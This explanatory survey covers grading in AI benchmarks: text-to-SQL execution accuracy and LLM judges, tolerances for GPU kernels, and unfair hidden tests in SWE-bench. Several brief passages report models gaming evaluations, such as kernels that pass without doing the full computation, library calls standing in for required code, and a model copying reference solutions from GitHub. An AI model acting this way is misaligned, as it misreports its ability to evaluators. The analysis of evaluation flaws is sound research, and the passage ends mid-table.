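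Klopfenstein and colleagues search for a separating database directly. They translate both queries into logical constraints and use a solver to look for tables of at most five rows on which the results differ. They then run the queries on those tables to confirm the difference. In our example, two employees with equal salaries would be enough to separate the queries.

The search lowered ten systems' scores on BIRD's development set by about 10 to 14 points, and the top system dropped to fourth place. But of the 50 newly rejected queries examined from that system, only 26% were the system's fault. The question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference was wrong in more than half. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but failed the search. The reference was faulty in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two. The search is better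 at detecting whether a query is equivalent to the reference, so it also rejects correct queries more often when the reference is wrong.

### How often experts disagree with execution accuracy

Kim and colleagues asked three SQL experts to judge 200 queries that two systems had written for BIRD. Half of the queries returned the same results as the reference query. In *ROSE*, Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 585 queries for Spider and BIRD on which two experts agreed. They report agreement scores instead of counts, but the counts can be calculated from the scores.

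| Study | Results matched, but experts called the query wrong | Results differed, but experts called the query correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 21 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| Pei and colleagues | 3 of 174 | 255 of 411 |

These results differ widely, possibly because the experts had different standards for queries that return the right answer on the current data but would fail on other data. Pei and colleagues also left out queries on which their experts disagreed, and they included newer systems. Neither pair of numbers should be treated as a general error rate for execution accuracy.

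The rate of false rejects also depends on which system wrote the query. Pourreza and Rafiei took 102 Spider questions that two systems had both failed, and judged the queries without knowing the source of each. They accepted 81.6% of the queries from a system based on GPT-4, 25.5% of those from a smaller fine-tuned model, and 67.3% of the reference queries. They had built the GPT-4 system themselves, so it matters that they judged the queries blind.

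### Asking a language model

*LLM-SQL-Solver* (2023) asks a model whether two queries are equivalent. When Kim and colleagues tried this on their 200 queries, the model agreed with the experts 76.5% of the time, compared with 81% for execution accuracy. The model wasn't given the question, so it couldn't detect a wrong reference query.

Their own method, FLEX, also gives the judge the question and any hints. It runs both queries first and chooses a checklist based on the outcome:

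- If the results match, the judge looks for faulty logic that the data may be hiding, such as mishandled ties. It doesn't see the results, because judges that saw identical tables accepted more wrong queries.
- If the results differ, the judge sees both tables. It considers whether the difference is harmless, whether the question has another reading, and whether the reference is wrong.

FLEX agreed with the experts on 93.5% of the queries. With FLEX as the grader, scores rose by about 2.6 points on average, and some systems' rankings changed by as many as five places on BIRD and eight on Spider. Some of that rise may come from leniency, since FLEX was right on 99 of the 100 queries whose results differed from the reference but on only 88 of the 100 whose results matched. The experts judged 79% of the matching queries and 17% of the differing ones correct. At those rates, a system that matches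 the reference on 57% of questions would be correct on about 52% (0.57 × 0.79 + 0.43 × 0.17), so its score would fall rather than rise.

Pei and colleagues make the judge less dependent on the reference. When the results differ, a model first decides from the question and the database alone whether the query is correct. If it accepts the query, they show the reference to a model and ask it to challenge the decision. On their 585 queries, this method agreed with the experts 91.8% of the time, compared with 79.0% for FLEX using the same model.

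The choice of grader can change which model scores higher. On Mini-Dev, GPT-5 scored 55.7% by execution accuracy and 88.9% by Pei and colleagues' method. CSC-SQL, a system fine-tuned for the task, scored 71.5% and 78.3%. Pei and colleagues attribute the smaller gap between CSC-SQL's scores to fine-tuning, which trains a model to follow the benchmark's conventions. For example, a model that has learned to write LIMIT 1 wherever the reference queries do will match them more often without answering the questions any better.

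*Iteration Without Elaboration* (2026) uses a much simpler judge, which compares the two answers under fixed rules that allow extra detail and ignore order. It would probably accept "Ana and Ben" where the reference has "Ana". It might also accept an unsorted list when the question asks for a ranking.

For some queries, comparing tables isn't practical. *FlinkEval* (2026) tests queries on streaming data, whose results keep changing as new data arrive. Two LLM judges score each query, and a third decides when they disagree. The paper doesn't report execution accuracy.

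*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) shows that a weak judge's agreement with people can be little better than chance. The paper measures agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On 200 random questions, the judge in use at a company scored 0.42, while two stronger models scored 0.93 and 0.94. The company's judge scored 0.04 on a harder set, made up mostly of queries it had flagged. It rejected queries for including "invalid grades" when a preview of the results contained valid codes it didn't recognize. Hiding the preview raised its score to 0.37, but it then missed 60% of the wrong queries, up from 14%.

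### Errors in the reference queries

In 2026 several groups checked the references by hand. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used an AI agent to look for suspicious examples, then verified them. They also covered Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, reviewed a random sample of BIRD, and *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected BIRD's whole development set. Liu and colleagues examined BIRD's finance questions but read only the 65 that at least one LLM judge had flagged.

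| Audit | Examples covered | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Zhu | 498 from BIRD Mini-Dev | 263 (52.8%) |
| Jin and Zhu | 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow | 76 (62.8%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 from BIRD's development set | 68 (34.0%) |
| *MCI-SQL* | 1,534, BIRD's full development set | 412 (26.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 106 on finance, from BIRD | 27 (25.5%), plus 16 ambiguous |

BIRD's training data have the same problem. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) corrected 52.1% of the reference queries in the training set.

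Some errors are clear. One BIRD reference returns the youngest person when the question asks for the oldest. In seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions, a query has to remove quotation marks from its output to pass, although the question doesn't state this requirement. Other cases are more debatable. Jin and Zhu count a reference as wrong if it computes a patient's age by subtracting the birth year from the current year, but BIRD's own hint gives that formula. A system that follows the hint will pass, so this kind of error may not change its score. Differences over what counts as an error probably explain much of the difference between the audits' results.

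BIRD's maintainers released a corrected development set in November 2025, after a review by five doctoral students and industry engineers. Of the 68 faulty examples that Zhou and colleagues had found, 47 remained unchanged.

To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and re-ran 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while another fell from second to eleventh. With only 100 questions, a few answers can change a system's rank, but the choice of questions can't explain most of the change. The ranking on the 100 questions before correction closely followed the ranking on the full development set (a rank correlation of 0.85), but only weakly resembled the ranking on the same questions after correction (0.32).

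Zhou and colleagues also built an automatic detector. Four language models answer each question, and the detector treats an example as more likely to be faulty when the models agree with one another but not with the reference. It also uses other clues, such as whether a "how many" question leads to a count. On the random sample, 81% of the examples it flagged were faulty. From its results, Zhou and colleagues estimate error rates of 37% for BIRD's development set and 27% for Spider's. They calculate that, with that many errors in BIRD, a gap of about five points or less between two systems is not statistically reliable, and the top system can't be distinguished from the next 20.

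Repairing an example can require changing the question and the data as well as the reference query. One BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so an 11-minute lap sorts as faster than a two-minute one, but no lap in the data was long enough to expose this. Jin and Zhu rewrote the reference to convert the times to numbers, and added an 11-minute lap so that queries with the old mistake would fail. They also reworded the question to cover every year of the race and to ask for the driver's ID. The salary example needs similar changes. Plain execution accuracy would accept the MAX query and reject the LIMIT query if the question were "List everyone who has the highest salary", the reference were the MAX query, and the data included a tie.

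## Numerical code: agreement with a reference within a tolerance

Programs that simulate a bridge or multiply large matrices mostly return decimals, and the results of two correct programs often differ in the last few digits, whereas two correct database queries often return exactly the same names and dates.

The cause is rounding. Computers usually store decimals in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps about seven. Around 100,000,000, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so the computer can't store 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. The sum of 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 therefore depends on the order of the additions:

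| Order | After the first step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 0 |
| (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 | 0 | 1 |

Most sums lose far less than this, but small differences are common on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among many threads and then combine the partial sums. *Raise tolerance for cspdarknet*, a note on a change to the machine-learning library PyTorch, describes a test that began to fail, probably because PyTorch had started running its loops in a different order. The developers then allowed a larger difference.

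### Loose and strict tolerances

A grader of numerical code usually accepts any output that is close enough to the reference. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, gives the usual rule:

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol · |y|

Here x is a number from the program and y is the matching number from the reference. The absolute tolerance, atol, matters most when y is near zero, and the relative tolerance, rtol, matters most when y is large. Every number in the output has to satisfy the rule.

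Suppose a loose grader sets both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.01, and a strict one sets both to 0.00001. If the reference is 2, the loose grader allows a difference of 0.03 and the strict one allows 0.00003.

| Reference | Output | Cause of the difference | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.000001 | Rounding | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 2.0006 | Rounding in a very long sum | Accept | Reject |
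| 2 | 2.02 | A wrong constant | Accept | Reject |
| 0.005 | 0 | The program always returns zero | Accept | Reject |

The strict grader makes one false reject, and the loose grader makes two false accepts. Setting both tolerances to 0.001 would give the right verdict in all four rows, but only because these bugs cause larger errors than rounding. No tolerance can separate a bug from rounding when the bug causes a smaller error than rounding.

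Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, measured this trade-off on GPU kernels, the programs that run on a GPU. Sarkar recorded how far the outputs of correct kernels differed from a more precise calculation, then set each new tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the largest errors. The earlier, hand-picked tolerances were up to 2,184 times wider. The new tolerances reduced the share of buggy test cases that passed from 26.8% to 17.6%, but increased the number of correct cases that failed from 0 to 20 out of 1,882. Because Sarkar set the tolerances using the same correct kernels, the tolerances may reject more kernels that are correct but do the arithmetic in a different order.

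### FEM-Bench: engineering simulations

*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write code for the finite element method, which engineers use to calculate how structures deform. The method divides an object into small pieces, describes each with equations, and solves all the equations together. The model has to write one Python function for each of the 33 tasks.

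After stripping formatting marks and surrounding text from the model's answer, the grader applies four steps. All but the first can easily fail a correct program:

| Step | Correct programs it can fail |
|---|---|
| Check that the code is valid Python | Hardly any, unless some surrounding text remains |
| Extract the first function and ignore the rest | One that defines a helper function above the main one |
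| Fail any import that the task doesn't list | One that uses another suitable library |
| Run the function and compare its outputs with the reference's | One that follows a different valid convention, or rounds differently by more than the tolerance |

The prompt requires the model to write nothing outside the function and to use only the listed imports. A program that breaks these rules may still contain correct mechanics. If it does, failing it is a false reject unless the benchmark is also meant to test instruction following.

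The comparison in the last step is recursive. If a function returns a dictionary that contains a list of matrices, the grader opens the dictionary, then the list, then each matrix, and compares the numbers within a tolerance. It stops at the first mismatch. A function passes only if it matches on every test input, so a function that gets one entry wrong in a 12 × 12 matrix receives no credit.

Some tasks have several correct outputs that are too far apart for a tolerance to cover. For example, one task asks for the load at which a frame buckles and the shape it buckles into. The shape is an eigenvector, so it remains valid if every number in it changes sign, such as from 0.5 to −0.5. It also remains valid if it is rescaled, unless the instructions fix its size. The benchmark's task template has a setting called `allow_negation_for_match`, which presumably makes the grader accept the shape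 with its signs reversed.

Such conventions may explain one of GPT-5's failures. GPT-5 solved 28 of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but it failed all five attempts at dividing a line into equal pieces, one of the simplest tasks. Llama 4 Scout passed that task, although it solved only six tasks in its single run. GPT-5's problem could therefore be the output format rather than the mathematics.

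GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 also failed every attempt at three tasks that require the model to derive a "geometric stiffness" matrix, which describes how existing forces in a beam change its stiffness. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues attribute the failures to missing knowledge, and Gemini's matrix did lack some terms. But they note that textbooks are less consistent about this matrix than about ordinary stiffness, so a comparison with one version is more likely to reject another valid one.

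### KernelBench: correct first, then fast

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can make 250 machine-learning computations written in PyTorch run faster on a GPU. The first 100 tasks each contain a single operation, the next 100 a short sequence of operations, and the last 50 a whole neural network.

The grader generates five random inputs of a fixed shape, runs both programs on them, and checks that the outputs agree within a tolerance. Sources differ on the original tolerance. *The FM Agent* (2025) gives 10⁻², while Sarkar gives a relative tolerance of 10⁻² and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵. In either case, the grader accepts errors of about 1%.

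Speed counts only if the outputs agree. The score, called fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the new program is both correct and more than p times as fast as the PyTorch version:

fast_p = (number of tasks with correct output and speedup > p) / (number of tasks)

If the PyTorch version takes 2 milliseconds and the new one takes 1, the speedup is 2. The task then counts towards fast₁ but not fast₂, which requires a speedup greater than 2.

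Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on 5 inputs and then on 100 inputs. The 50 kernels that passed all 5 also passed all 100, and the 19 that returned wrong values failed every time. This suggests that five inputs of that kind are enough, but the experiment couldn't show whether other kinds of input would reveal more errors.

Zhu and colleagues found that the grader varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory. For some tasks, changing the numbers didn't change the correct answer either. One task computes mean(softmax(x)), where softmax turns a list of n numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. Another computes relu(x − 2), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the answer is always zero.

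To measure the effect, they took three generated kernels for each single-operation task and asked a language model to find possible flaws and write tests that would expose them. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on a large set of kernels from an earlier project. KernelBench's check had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

Whether some of these kernels count as failures depends on what the task requires. According to Ouyang and colleagues, each task specifies an exact input shape, and the best kernel depends on that shape. A kernel that works only for that shape could count as a correct answer, even though it would not be safe to use with other shapes. The 31 points measure how many kernels fail a broader requirement than the original one.

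Sarkar planted typical mistakes in nine kernels, and all nine passed a check that used one fixed shape and a loose tolerance. One softmax kernel went wrong only when the row length didn't fill the block of numbers that the GPU processes at once. It failed on 13 of 30 randomly chosen shapes, but on none of 10 shapes with regular sizes. A stricter tolerance wouldn't have exposed the bug at those regular sizes. A check that varied the shapes and used tolerances suited to each operation caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones.

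### Repairs and successors

Several groups have since changed the tasks or the grader. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) dropped tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors could overwhelm the result, and tasks whose outputs barely change with the input. *KernelBench v0.1*, the original authors' update from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, supports a wider range of random inputs and includes a guide to spotting physically impossible speeds.

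*The FM Agent* tightened the tolerance to 10⁻⁴, which may be too strict for some tasks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose 10⁻³ in *KernelBench-Verified* because they estimate that rounding in long parallel sums can cause errors of about 6 × 10⁻⁴.

Zhang and colleagues also test each kernel on four versions of the input: the original numbers and those numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01, and by −1. They keep the input's shape the same because they consider specializing for one shape a legitimate way to make a kernel faster. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one model's kernel passed the original check but failed one of these tests. Some of those kernels had passed without doing the full computation.

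Others had unstable arithmetic. One kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is algebraically correct, but it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so rounding can make the result very inaccurate. The variance of 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002 is 2/3, but in single precision both terms round to 100,020,000 and the formula gives 0. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

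With the new tests and a faster PyTorch baseline, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the drop came from the baseline, because the original comparison had not enabled a PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on modern GPUs by using slightly less precise arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues removed three tasks that could not be fixed. The correct output of these tasks is zero for every input, so a program that immediately returns zeros is correct. PyTorch's *KernelFalcon* reports 100% correctness on the full set of 250 tasks, which included these three.

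Newer benchmarks cover more hardware and other programming languages. *KernelBenchX* (2026) runs 176 tasks on six GPUs. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) measures how much of the running time is spent in code written in the required language. Kimi K2.6 got 23 operations right, but code in that language took up most of the running time in only 10 of them. In many of the others, existing library code did the computation. Comparing outputs can't reveal this, since library code gives correct results.

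### More accurate than the reference

A tolerance limits how far an answer can be from the reference, so a program can fail for being more accurate than the reference. Suppose the reference adds 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 in that order and, because of rounding, returns 0. A program that returns the exact answer, 1, will fail unless the absolute tolerance is at least 1, and a tolerance that wide would also accept −1. A relative tolerance doesn't help, because it is multiplied by the reference value, which is 0.

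Running the reference in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, gives 1 for this sum, but the same error occurs with larger numbers. For example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 in double precision.

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead uses double precision to estimate how unreliable the reference is. It runs the reference in both single and double precision, and usually sets the tolerance at four times the 99th percentile of the gap between the results. A program that is more accurate than the single-precision reference should then usually pass, because the tolerance covers most of the reference's error. If the gap is too wide, as it would be for our sum, the audit leaves the question unresolved instead of passing or failing the program.

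They used this method, with checks on forbidden library calls and timing, to audit six existing graders. The graders rejected between 5.2% and 12.2% of the 172 kernels that passed the audit. Some of these rejections may be due to rounding, and others to a grader misclassifying a permitted library call as forbidden.

A grader could also measure how far both programs' outputs are from a high-precision result, and accept the new program if its error is no larger than the reference's. But someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable when a program is faster and less accurate. The PyTorch setting that Zhang and colleagues turned on barely reduces the accuracy of neural networks, but the same loss of precision could matter in an engineering simulation.

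For some problems, a test can compare a program's output with a formula from theory, without running a reference solution. If a beam is fixed at one end and carries a load F at the other, the loaded end should move by FL³/(3EI), where L is the beam's length, E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. FEM-Bench's tasks come with tests of this kind, which the benchmark uses to check its reference code. Such formulas exist mainly for simple cases, and engineers use simulations for structures that have none.

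## SWE-bench: hidden tests that reject correct patches

Developers usually write a few tests when they fix a bug, and those tests stay in the project's history. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, uses them to grade language models, because there is no theoretical formula for checking a bug fix.

SWE-bench's tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, a short written report. A developer then submits a pull request, a proposed change that often includes new tests as well as new code. Each task combines a resolved issue with the project's code from just before the fix. The new code in the pull request becomes the reference patch, and the new tests become hidden tests. The benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025).

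The model reads the issue, explores the old code and writes its own patch. The grader then runs two sets of hidden tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains:

| Set of tests | On the old code | On the reference patch | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL_TO_PASS | Fail | Pass | Confirm that the patch resolves the issue |
| PASS_TO_PASS | Pass | Pass | Confirm that the patch doesn't break anything else |

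A patch has to pass every test in both sets, so one unfair test is enough to fail a correct patch.

Many SWE-bench tasks work well. In one from SymPy, an algebra library, a user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The hidden test calls `kernS` on that text and compares the result with the correct expression, so any correct fix will pass, however it is implemented.

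A task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn shows how a hidden test can reject a correct patch. A user reported that a function accepts an argument called `copy` but ignores it. The developers decided to keep ignoring the argument and to warn users that it would be removed later. The hidden test requires the exact wording of that warning, which the developers chose while discussing the pull request. The model can't see the pull request, and the issue doesn't mention a warning.

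This is a reasonable test for the developers to write. They had already chosen the wording, so checking for it took no extra effort and would catch later mistakes. The test is unfair only when used to grade someone who has read nothing but the issue. According to *Relic* (2026), hidden tests are fair as long as they don't check hidden requirements. If the instructions say that a program must read JSON and CSV files, a hidden test can use any valid file in those formats, but it can't use a YAML file, because the instructions never mentioned that format.

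### Screening the tasks by hand

In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to find the unfair tasks. Each of 1,699 tasks went to three developers, who rated two possible problems, a vague issue and tests that reject valid solutions, from 0 to 3. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer gave either problem a 2 or 3, or reported another major fault.

This filter removed 68.3% of the tasks. At least one reviewer objected to the tests in 61.1% of tasks and to the issue in 38.3%. These figures are high partly because one objection was enough to flag a task. If the three reviewers had been independent and equally strict, each would have objected to the tests in only about 27% of tasks, since 1 − 0.73³ is about 0.61. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, but accepted losing some good tasks.

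OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks and called them SWE-bench Verified. The best score with its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the old tests had been rejecting correct patches.

### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% and rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models. OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked any problem they reported.

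| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce details of one implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for functions the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are likely to be most common. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. That is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, and a model can pass an unfair test by happening to make the same choices as the original developer.

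A model that solved none of these 82 tasks but all the others would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Small differences between the leading models could therefore depend largely on how they did on unfair tests.

### A narrow test and a wide one

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws class diagrams. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. For a class containing `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

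The developer who fixed this put some of the new code in a function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests begin by importing it:

```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`. If a model writes the same logic under another name, or puts it in an existing function, the test file's import fails, so none of the tests in that file run, including any that would have checked the diagram. The model gets no credit even if its diagrams are correct.

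The task sympy-18199 has wide tests. SymPy's `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user pointed out that it missed the answer x = 0 when p divides a, as with a = 17 × 17 and p = 17.

The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task description includes only the report about the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. Unlike the `get_annotation` tests, these tests check behaviour that users would care about, but the task description doesn't mention it.

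### Passing an unfair test from memory

All of these projects are public, so their code and documentation are probably in the models' training data. A model that has memorized a project's later versions may be able to produce what an unfair test requires.

OpenAI found evidence of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1 or 4.2. It concluded that the code it was given came from just before that change, and added the parameter.

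To see how common such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the reference patch and was trying to elicit what the models had memorized, so a separate judge checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced a reference patch or the exact wording of a description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for a Django task given only the task's ID.

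A pass of this kind isn't necessarily a false accept, because the patch may be correct. But the unfair test now separates models by what they have memorized. Suppose two models can each solve 80% of the 418 tasks that the audit didn't find flawed. The first passes none of the 82 flawed tasks, and the second has memorized enough to pass 31 of them. They would score 66.9% and 73.1%. The second model would score higher only because the tests reject fewer of its correct patches.

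### SWE-Bench Pro and its audit

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark made from larger code changes. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript (Dan, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026). People wrote a list of requirements for each task and described the functions the solution should provide, which ought to prevent cases like `get_annotation`. The original paper, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), reported that the best models at the time solved about 23% of the tasks, compared with more than 70% on Verified.

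Eight months later the best score was 80.3%. OpenAI audited this benchmark too and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

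Most of the problems fell into four categories:

| Category | What is wrong | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They enforce details of the implementation that the prompt leaves open | False reject |
| Underspecified prompt | It leaves out requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer | False reject |
| Low-coverage tests | They check only part of the requested feature | False accept |
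| Misleading prompt | It describes the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False reject |

The top two rows use OpenAI's new names for narrow and wide tests. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests, the subject of the next section. Both counts leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. It called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. It argued that issues and pull requests are poor material because people write them for colleagues who can discuss a change at length, so the description, the code and the tests often don't match.

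Ganhotra (2026) objects in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its conclusions without listing the broken tasks. Without that list, nobody else can recalculate a model's score using only the sound tasks.

### How a model can score 80.3% when 30% of tasks are broken

Models can pass some broken tasks; otherwise, no model could score much above 70%. The 80.3% score means that a model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, the minimum is 56.

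Low-coverage tests make a task easier, so they explain some of these passes. The engineers labeled about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark) as having such tests. Even if the model passed all 69, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other faults. The same calculation with the agents' labels gives at least 26.

A model can pass an overly strict test by choosing the same name or message as the original developer, especially if the project has clear conventions, or by remembering the fix. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 includes a note about evidence of memorization with the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. Some models have also looked up the answer. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. The model still solved only 237 of those tasks after they blocked access to GitHub.

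The grade on a broken task is therefore unreliable, and the error can go in either direction. This makes the 80.3% score hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how many of the passes were on broken tasks. If the model passed all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken, it solved only 338 of the 482 sound ones, or 70%. If it passed 105 of the broken tasks, it solved every sound one.

### Detecting unfair tests automatically

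Expert audits are expensive, and someone has to repeat them for each new benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried a cheaper method with two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each judge reads the task description and the new tests, but not the project's code or the reference patch. It decides whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and gives a score:

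| Score | What the FAIL_TO_PASS tests check |
|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour that the description states |
| 2 | Behaviour that a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error |
| 3 | One valid choice among several, such as the exact wording of a message |
| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix, such as the name of a new function that the description doesn't mention |

The method flags a task only when both judges give it a 3 or 4. In a validation test, it flagged 100 of 112 tasks that earlier human audits had found too strict. It also flagged 4 of 94 tasks that reviewers had approved and nearly all the top systems had solved. Both sets were clear cases, so the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

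The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The Verified count is higher than OpenAI's 82 partly because the judges read every task, including those that models usually pass. The top 30 systems on the Verified leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

The flagged tasks might have low pass rates because they are harder, not because their tests are unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore collected 2,186 of those 30 systems' patches that had failed a flagged task's FAIL_TO_PASS tests without breaking anything else. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen any test requirement that the task description didn't support. The loosened tests still had to reject the old code and accept both the reference patch and the patches that had passed before. Under the loosened tests, 1,331 (61%) of the failed patches passed.

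Weaker tests will pass more patches whether or not the original tests were unfair, so the researchers also ran controls on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. When they forced the model to loosen a requirement, 29% of the failed patches passed, most of them from five tasks. They then let the model decide whether to loosen the tests in both groups, without showing it the judges' findings. It loosened none of the tests for the 79 unflagged tasks, but loosened enough for the flagged tasks that 49% of the failed patches passed. This evidence is weaker because the same model had also served as one of the judges.

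If all 1,331 patches were correct, each of the 30 systems would have solved 33 to 60 more tasks, and 28 of them would change rank, by up to ten places. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as a maximum, because a patch that passes the looser tests may still be wrong.

One clear false reject came from a task to add a length limit to the HTML of Django's login form. The original test required the limit to be stored as the number 255, so some patches failed because they stored it as the text '255', even though this produces the same page.

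The task pylint-4661 shows the risk of loosening a test. Users wanted pylint to stop storing data in a hidden folder in their home directory and to follow a standard that puts data in `~/.local/share`. The developers chose the folder for temporary cache files instead, and the original test requires that location. All 30 systems' patches failed the original test and passed the loosened one. But the loosened test accepts almost any full path that contains "pylint", so it would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to use.

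### Adding the missing details to the instructions

Another way to repair an unfair task is to keep the tests and tell the model what they require. This avoids weakening the tests, but it can reveal part of the solution.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) looks for the least information that makes a task fair. It proposes listing only the new names that the tests and the solution have to share. For a task from Ansible, a tool for managing servers, the hint gives the name, file and arguments of a new function, `get_best_parsable_locale`. A fuller hint in the style of SWE-Bench Pro also gives the command to run, the language settings to prefer and the error to raise. It is 13 times as long and leaves the model much less to work out.

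The shorter lists seem almost as useful as longer ones. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 of 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks when the hints listed an average of 1.2 names per task, and between 92 and 95 when they listed more, up to an average of 17.2. Each result comes from a single attempt per task, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

Checking for missing names is easy to automate. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop a feature in several stages, scans for names that appear in the tests but not in the instructions before any model attempts a task. The scan doesn't catch every hidden requirement, and later checks removed five tasks because their tests required behaviour that the instructions didn't mention.

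### A corrected SWE-Bench Pro

The most thorough repair so far is SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Dan and colleagues released in October 2026. An LLM agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch. An LLM judge read strong models' failed attempts to find reasonable patches that the tests had rejected. Together these checks flagged 200 tasks, which 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing. A final review then covered the whole benchmark.

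| Defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| The grading setup decides the result | 228 | 19 |
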